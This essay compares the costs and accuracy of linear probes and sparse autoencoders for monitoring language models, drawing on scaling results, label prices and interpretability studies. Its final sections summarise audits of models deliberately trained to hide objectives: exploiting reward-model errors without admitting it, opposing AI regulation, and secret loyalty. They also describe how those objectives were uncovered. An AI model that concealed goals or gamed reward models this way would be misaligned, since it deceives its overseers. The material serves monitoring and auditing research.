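Running the larger model takes almost ten times as much compute per token, but on three of the six tasks it needs so many fewer examples that harvesting the activations takes less compute overall. The saving on labels is even larger. However, an error of 0.15 is too high for most monitors, and no model in this family reached 0.05 on true or false statements, policy violations or jailbreaks, even with a million labels.

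Probes on larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because these probes have more weights, and classifiers with more weights usually need more examples. A probe that reads every layer has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. A plausible explanation is that larger models separate the relevant concepts more cleanly, so a rough estimate of the probe's direction works well.

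The evidence that the halfway point falls as models grow is much stronger than the evidence that it falls with the square root of size. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent separately for each family, the halfway point fell as N^−0.64 in Qwen3.5 but only as N^−0.11 in Ministral-3. Families also differ at the same size. At 8 billion parameters, the halfway point ranges from about 140 labels in Qwen3.5 to 1,200 in Qwen2.5. Anyone planning a probe for a new family therefore has to measure a few of its smaller models first. When fitted to a family's smaller models, the size formula predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models measured.

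The formulas were fitted on base models, but most monitors are used on models that have had further training after pretraining. A single-layer probe had lower error on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base versions at every model size and every number of labels, so the formulas would overstate the labels needed for the chat versions. Nobody has tested the formulas on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

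On factual statements in Qwen2.5, a probe on one layer at the last token did better than a probe that reads every layer and token until there were about 10,000 labels for the larger models and 30,000 for the smaller ones. With a million labels, the probe that reads everything had an AUROC 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. Storing activations from every layer of a very large model may therefore barely improve a probe on a task like this.

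### Where size doesn't help

Several other studies find that larger models are easier to probe. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across four model families. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. The share that a probe could detect ranged from 13% in a 14-million-parameter model to 94% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

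The trend isn't universal. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), models below a billion parameters stayed near chance, but all the larger ones ended with similar accuracy, between 0.65 and 0.71. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) finds that probes generally predict a writer's language proficiency better on larger models, although a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion one when results were averaged over all layers. This seems to be because one type of probe did unusually badly on the larger model.

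Using a larger model also doesn't make up for narrow training data. When the models in Kumar's study answered in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech or poetry, the deception probes on the largest model did no better than chance, and larger models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones. Adding four of the eight styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.98 for both the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models. A team therefore has to pay for more varied examples whatever the size of its model.

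### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many MLPs for each token, so the compute for pretraining and harvesting depends on its active parameters, while the compute for training a dictionary depends on the activation length. The number of active parameters therefore replaces 12Ld² in the formulas for shares. If a developer replaced a dense model's MLPs with experts so that each token used a quarter as many parameters, and kept the same layers and activation length, training a suite would take the same amount of compute, but that amount would be four times as large a share of pretraining compute.

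Real designs usually add parameters through experts while keeping the activations short. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has 61 layers, activations of 7,168 numbers and 32 billion active parameters. Under the first table's assumptions, its suite would take 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 1/27 as much as for the dense trillion-parameter model. This is 1.9% of pretraining compute, close to the dense model's 1.6%, because pretraining also takes less compute.

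That estimate assumes 229,000 latents per dictionary. If the number of concepts depends on everything the model has learned, and therefore on its total parameters, each dictionary may need as many latents as one for the dense model. With 817,000 latents, the share would be 6.7%, not counting any extra tokens needed to train them. OpenAI's comparison of subject models doesn't settle this, since it used a single architecture.

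On the evidence of two models, a probe on a mixture-of-experts model gets much of the accuracy of a large model with the compute of a small one. Collecting activations from the trillion-parameter example would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than for the dense 70-billion model, although the hardware still has to hold all trillion parameters in memory. Probe accuracy seems to depend more on the total number of parameters than on the number active. In Wu and Wei's tests, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, had a probe error of 0.044. The trend for dense models in that family predicts 0.028 at 35 billion and 0.089 at 3 billion. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, also came out closer to its total size than to its active size on a logarithmic scale.

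## Comparing the two bills, and what each one buys

Training all of Gemma Scope took about a million times as much compute as training one probe, but it can cost only about twice as much once the probe's training data is included. At current rental prices, the suite's compute costs about $125,000. Paying cybersecurity experts to write and label a training set the size of Gemini's could cost about half that. A dictionary can recover its cost only if it replaces probes, but probes usually work better when researchers already know what they are looking for. The stronger reason to train a dictionary is that it may reveal something nobody thought to look for.

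### Compute at current prices

H100s now rent for slightly more than the $2.50 an hour assumed so far. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also includes the largest cloud providers and stands at $2.82. The table assumes the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

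| | H100-hours | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | $0.11 | $0.15 |
| One dictionary with 131,072 latents | 133 | $370 | $470 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 46,000 | $125,000 | $161,000 |

Storage can cost more than the compute. Keeping Gemma Scope's 20 pebibytes of activations on owned disks for 100 days would cost about $25,000 at the prices used earlier. Rented cloud storage would cost about $450,000 a month.

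These figures also leave out failed runs and tuning. Chanin's total compute was two or three times the reported amount, and the same ratio would raise Gemma Scope's bill to between $250,000 and $375,000. Research code often runs well below 40% of peak speed, which could double that bill. Employing one engineer for half a year at $120 an hour would add about as much as the suite's compute cost before these adjustments.

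Probes have hidden costs too, but mostly in people's time. Fitting all 2,500 designs in Google DeepMind's automated search would cost about $35 by the earlier estimate, not counting the language model that wrote them. Paying the engineers who built the search and the data pipeline surely cost far more.

### The price of a label

Pay for labelling work varies widely. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article, experts working through the recruiting company Mercor earn an average of $111 an hour, while the average AI trainer earns $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites advertised rates of up to $120 for software engineers and $400 for civil rights attorneys. Pay can differ greatly even for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found platforms offering between $24 and $300 an hour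 for work in law, medicine and finance in early December 2026.

AI companies pay more than these wages because the platforms take a share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its annualized gross revenue reached $2 billion in June. Customers therefore seem to pay roughly a third more than the experts receive.

A language model is far cheaper. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, writing a 1,000-token example costs one cent, and having the model read and score it costs about 0.4 cents more.

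The next table estimates the cost of 3,175 examples, the number in Gemini's training set. The wages come from the sources above, but the minutes per example are guesses, and the totals exclude the platform's share.

| Who writes or labels the examples | Cost per example | Cost of 3,175 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $0.014 | $44 |
| General annotator, 2 minutes at $31 an hour | $1.03 | $3,300 |
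| Security engineer, 10 minutes at $120 an hour | $20 | $63,500 |
| Civil rights attorney, 15 minutes at $400 an hour | $100 | $317,500 |

Gemma Scope's compute costs about 2,800 times as much as a probe with machine-made labels, 38 times as much as one with labels from general annotators, and twice as much as one with labels from security engineers. It costs less than half as much as a probe that needs 3,175 examples from attorneys. A single dictionary costs $370 in compute, about as much as 18 examples from a security engineer.

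Testing the probe would add about $28,000, because Gemini's validation and test sets contain 1,401 short attacks at $20 each. But experts don't have to write every example. Many of Gemini's harmless examples were ordinary user traffic, so $63,500 is probably too high for a team that uses its experts carefully.

Machine labelling doesn't always save this much. In the concrete study, extracting data from a research paper cost $7.20 with a person earning $20 an hour and $1.17 with GPT-4o, which had to process over 250,000 tokens per paper. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that labelling a video cost 34% to 51% as much with a commercial model as with a person, and 7% as much with a model on the company's own hardware. Short prompts are relatively cheap to label, but a team training a probe on long agent transcripts, which can also run to hundreds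 of thousands of tokens, will probably pay much more per label.

### Names for the latents

The cost of a dictionary also includes describing its latents. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million latents. Checking whether the descriptions are right costs much more.

Paulo and colleagues describe two fairly cheap checks. In detection, a language model is given a description and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those words are the ones that activate the latent. With 100 passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection costs $5,880 per million latents and fuzzing $6,760. The judge reads 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per latent for each check, while the description is based on 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge costs about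 nine times as much.

These checks are much cheaper than simulation, an older method in which a model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing and checking 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Later methods generally cost more per latent, because they use longer prompts, stronger models or repeated tests. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes descriptions in a structured pattern language instead of free text. Describing the roughly 25,000 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary this way would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini or $1,088 with GPT-4o. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, including $45 for the checks.

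Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose a description of a latent, write 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revise the description after seeing the results. This costs about $0.006 per latent with a small model and up to $0.13 with the strongest ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measured cost rather than an estimate. Judging 141 latents from a protein-structure model cost $28.76, after a 50% discount for batch processing.

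The last column below applies each price to Gemma Scope's 30 million latents. That counts each latent once, not once for every sparsity setting.

| Source | What the price covers | Per latent | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Description | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Detection and fuzzing | $0.013 | $380,000 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | Description by GPT-4o mini | $0.0026 | $78,000 |
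| *Semantic Regexes* | Description by GPT-4o | $0.044 | $1.3 million |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Description and checks | $0.093 | $2.8 million |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Description, tests and revision | $0.006 to $0.13 | $180,000 to $3.9 million |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | Judging | $0.20 | $6.1 million |

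Describing every latent and checking the descriptions would therefore cost about three times as much as Gemma Scope's compute at the 2024 prices, and possibly much more with newer methods. The last row is the least certain because protein latents may need different tests from language latents.

It isn't obvious that the expensive methods are worth the money. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description beat the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But they compared each original with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would be rated best 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, revisions won only 64% of the time. The revisions clearly help in some cases, such as a latent for informal French that the first description had missed, but the win rates are weak evidence of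 a general improvement.

Wider dictionaries may also be harder to describe. *FADE* (2025) measures whether text written to match a description activates the latent. The average score, where higher is better, fell from 0.57 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents to 0.46 for one with 65,000. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that wider dictionaries score higher on their test. The results could both be right because the tests differ. For a latent that activates on one particular drug, the description "medical text" can be good enough to tell its passages from random ones, but too vague for writing a passage that activates it.

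Some latents are hard to describe because they rarely activate. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,072 latents, 15% never activated, so there was nothing to base a description on. Using longer passages cut that share to 5%, and using text closer to the dictionary's training data cut it to 1%. A rare latent may be the one a safety researcher wants, so it could be worth running far more text to describe it.

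People can still help at a reasonable price if they don't have to read everything. In *DECODE* (2026), each of three experts spent about two hours diagnosing problems with the automatic descriptions of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. They inspected a small selection, and a program extended their judgments to the rest. At Mercor's average wage, two hours of work costs $222.

The easiest way to save money is to describe latents only as researchers need them. A researcher investigating one suspicious conversation needs descriptions of only the latents active in it, not all 30 million. This works for occasional investigations, but it prevents researchers from searching the whole dictionary for a concept by keyword.

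### When a dictionary pays for itself

A laboratory pays once to train a sparse autoencoder and can then use it for any number of questions about the same model, while each new probe needs its own labelled data. If the autoencoder saves money on each question, the total savings will exceed its training cost after enough questions.

Let F be the fixed cost of training the dictionary and describing its latents, P the cost of one probe, and D the cost of using the dictionary for one question. D isn't zero, because someone has to find the right latent and test it on labelled examples. Let r be the share of questions for which the latent works well enough to replace a probe. For the remaining questions, the laboratory has to train the probe anyway. For Q questions, the two approaches cost:

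probes only: Q × P

dictionary first: F + Q × (D + (1 − r) × P)

The dictionary is cheaper when:

Q > F ÷ (r × P − D)

If r × P is no larger than D, the dictionary never pays for itself, however many questions there are.

Suppose a probe needs 1,000 labels, while finding and testing a latent needs only 100. At the 2024 prices, Gemma Scope's compute, descriptions and checks cost about $510,000. A single dictionary with 131,072 latents costs about $2,000, most of it for checking the descriptions. The table shows how many questions researchers would need to answer with each before the savings on labels covered its cost.

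| Price per label | Suite, r = 100% | Suite, r = 50% | One dictionary, r = 100% | One dictionary, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.014 | 40,000 | 91,000 | 160 | 360 |
| $1 | 570 | 1,300 | 3 | 5 |
| $20 | 29 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

With expert labels, a single dictionary would pay for itself on the first question, and the whole suite would do so after 29 good answers. With machine labels, the suite would need 40,000 good answers, which is more questions than any laboratory is likely to ask. The financial case for dictionaries therefore weakens as language models get better at labelling. Cheaper models also reduce the cost of describing latents, but not the cost of the GPUs.

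Suites look worse over several generations of models, because each new model needs a new suite but labelled attack prompts can be reused. If the same questions apply to three successive models, the laboratory pays for three suites and one set of labels, and the break-even point at $20 a label rises from 29 questions to 85. Labels for a model's own behaviour, such as deception, can't be reused, because the new model will behave differently and someone has to label its responses too.

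For outside researchers, F is often close to zero. Google DeepMind releases its dictionaries for free, and Paulo and colleagues have published descriptions for several of them. A researcher studying Gemma can therefore try a dictionary and pay only for the labels needed to test it.

All of this assumes that finding a latent takes a tenth as many labels as training a probe. If it takes the same number, then P and D are equal and the dictionary saves nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison on 113 tasks suggests that this is close to the truth, since dictionaries didn't help on average even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. The value of r also has to be fairly high. In the example, a dictionary that could replace only one probe in ten wouldn't pay for itself at any label price.

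### The same task with both tools

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on the realistic safety problem of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The team had some reason to expect dictionaries to do well. If a dictionary has a clean latent for harmful intent, a classifier that uses only that latent can't rely on accidental features of the training data, such as length or phrasing.

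An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The best single latent couldn't separate even the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, but was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, so the dictionary seems to have lost some of the relevant information.

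The team announced that it was giving dictionaries a lower priority, although Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. One task is limited evidence, and harmful intent may be an especially bad fit for a single latent. It ranges from fraud to weapons, so a dictionary could easily have many latents for specific kinds of harm and none for harm in general.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used simpler concepts and got a similar result. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, such as a sad sentence about science in the past tense. They then compared probes with several kinds of dictionary on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Probe scores tracked each concept substantially better than the best single latent did, until two concepts occurred together in about 90% of the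 training data. At that point the probe could no longer distinguish the target concept from the other. The paper recommends supervised methods when the concepts of interest are already known.

This comparison favours probes, because it allows a dictionary only one latent per concept. The dictionaries contained nearly all the information about each concept, but spread across about ten latents. Chanin's audit shows a milder version of the same problem on the 113 tasks. With a Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents, classifiers averaged 76.3% accuracy using one latent and 80.0% using five. Chanin found this test to be the most reliable of the audited tests of dictionary quality, apart from reconstruction error, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

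The extra latents add to the cost because somebody looking for one concept has to find ten latents, check them all, and work out how to combine them. The obvious way to combine them is to fit a classifier on labelled examples, which brings back the labelling cost that the dictionary was supposed to avoid.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Sparse autoencoders and probes can both fail when familiar concepts appear together in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with artificial activations built from known concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, while the test pairs A with C. A safety monitor faces the same situation if it was trained on malware requests in English and poems in French, and then receives a malware request written as a French poem.

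Probes fail because superposition causes interference between concepts. During training, a probe can learn to cancel the interference from concepts that usually appear with the one it detects, but it hasn't learned to cancel the interference from new ones.

The paper roughly estimates how many dimensions a linear probe would need to avoid this. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, recovering the active ones with a weighted sum takes about 20,000 dimensions. A method that searches for the best sparse combination needs only about 920. Many language models have activations with around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but not for the weighted sum. The numbers are rough because the scaling formulas leave out constants, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model has. The gap is still large enough to show that the weighted sum needs many more dimensions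 than the search.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has trouble here too, even though a dictionary is meant to find sparse combinations. It uses a fixed encoder that learned which combinations were common in its training data, instead of searching for a combination for each activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with such a search, but this didn't fix the problem because the dictionary's directions were wrong. When they gave the same search the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations.

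The method therefore works in principle, but nobody has a good way to learn the right directions at scale. An older dictionary-learning method found better directions in small problems but failed in large ones. On real activations, searching with a learned dictionary beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. This search would take more compute to run, because it solves a small optimisation problem for every activation instead of making one pass through an encoder.

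For a team choosing today, none of this favours paying for a sparse autoencoder. Adding more combinations to the probe's training data is cheaper. The data can't cover every combination, but it only has to cover the ones attackers are likely to use.

### Finding what nobody labelled

The comparison so far assumes that someone knows what to look for. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks won't reveal that a model also flatters its users or has a secret loyalty. A dictionary might reveal such a behaviour if it has a latent for it and someone notices that the latent is active when it shouldn't be.

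Dictionaries can suggest ideas that researchers hadn't written down in advance. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that looked for latents associated with how readers respond to text. A latent for being surprised or shocked predicted more engagement with news stories, and one for food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. The researchers needed data on engagement and ratings, but they didn't need to guess that surprise or food safety mattered.

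The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automates part of such a search. It compares groups of prompts, lists the latents that are more active in one group, and uses a language model to screen the list, after which only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates remain. The remaining latents for languages, code, mathematics and harmful content were all much more active on matching prompts than on random ones. But a user still had to specify the subject, so these tests show that the agent can find latents for a chosen subject, but they give little evidence about whether it would find a problem nobody suspected.

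Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries to find accidental patterns and bad labels in datasets, then got similar results from baselines that didn't use a dictionary. An ordinary probe can also help someone explore a dataset, since they can read the examples it scores highest and see what those examples have in common.

The best-known test of discovery is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to admit doing so. The model had learned about these supposed errors from invented documents, one of which might claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model,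 without knowing what to look for.

Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit revealing behavior from the model. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This is evidence that access beyond a chat window helps. It doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the invented documents.

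A much cheaper method worked on the same model. Training had taught the model to conceal its objective when playing the assistant, but not when playing the user. When the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, its output revealed information about the errors it was exploiting. The method requires control over the conversation's format, but no dictionary or labels. It may not work on a model that has learned to conceal its objective in every role.

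*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, repeats the exercise on a larger scale. An AI agent investigates 56 models with different sets of tools. The models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, especially those that use another language model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that gave useful evidence on their own didn't improve the agent's results, perhaps because the agent couldn't use them well.

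These tests all use behaviours that researchers deliberately put into the model, usually by training it on a narrow set of documents or conversations. A problem that developed during ordinary training could be harder to provoke by talking to the model, and might or might not have its own latent. Dictionaries could be more useful in such cases, but researchers can't score a search for problems they don't already know about.

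A developer who wants to try a dictionary for discovery can train just one instead of a whole suite. One dictionary at a middle layer costs about $370 in compute, and describing 1,000 suspicious-looking latents would cost about $200 even at the highest price in the table. If one of those latents turns out to matter, the developer can collect examples of the corresponding behaviour and train a probe to detect it.
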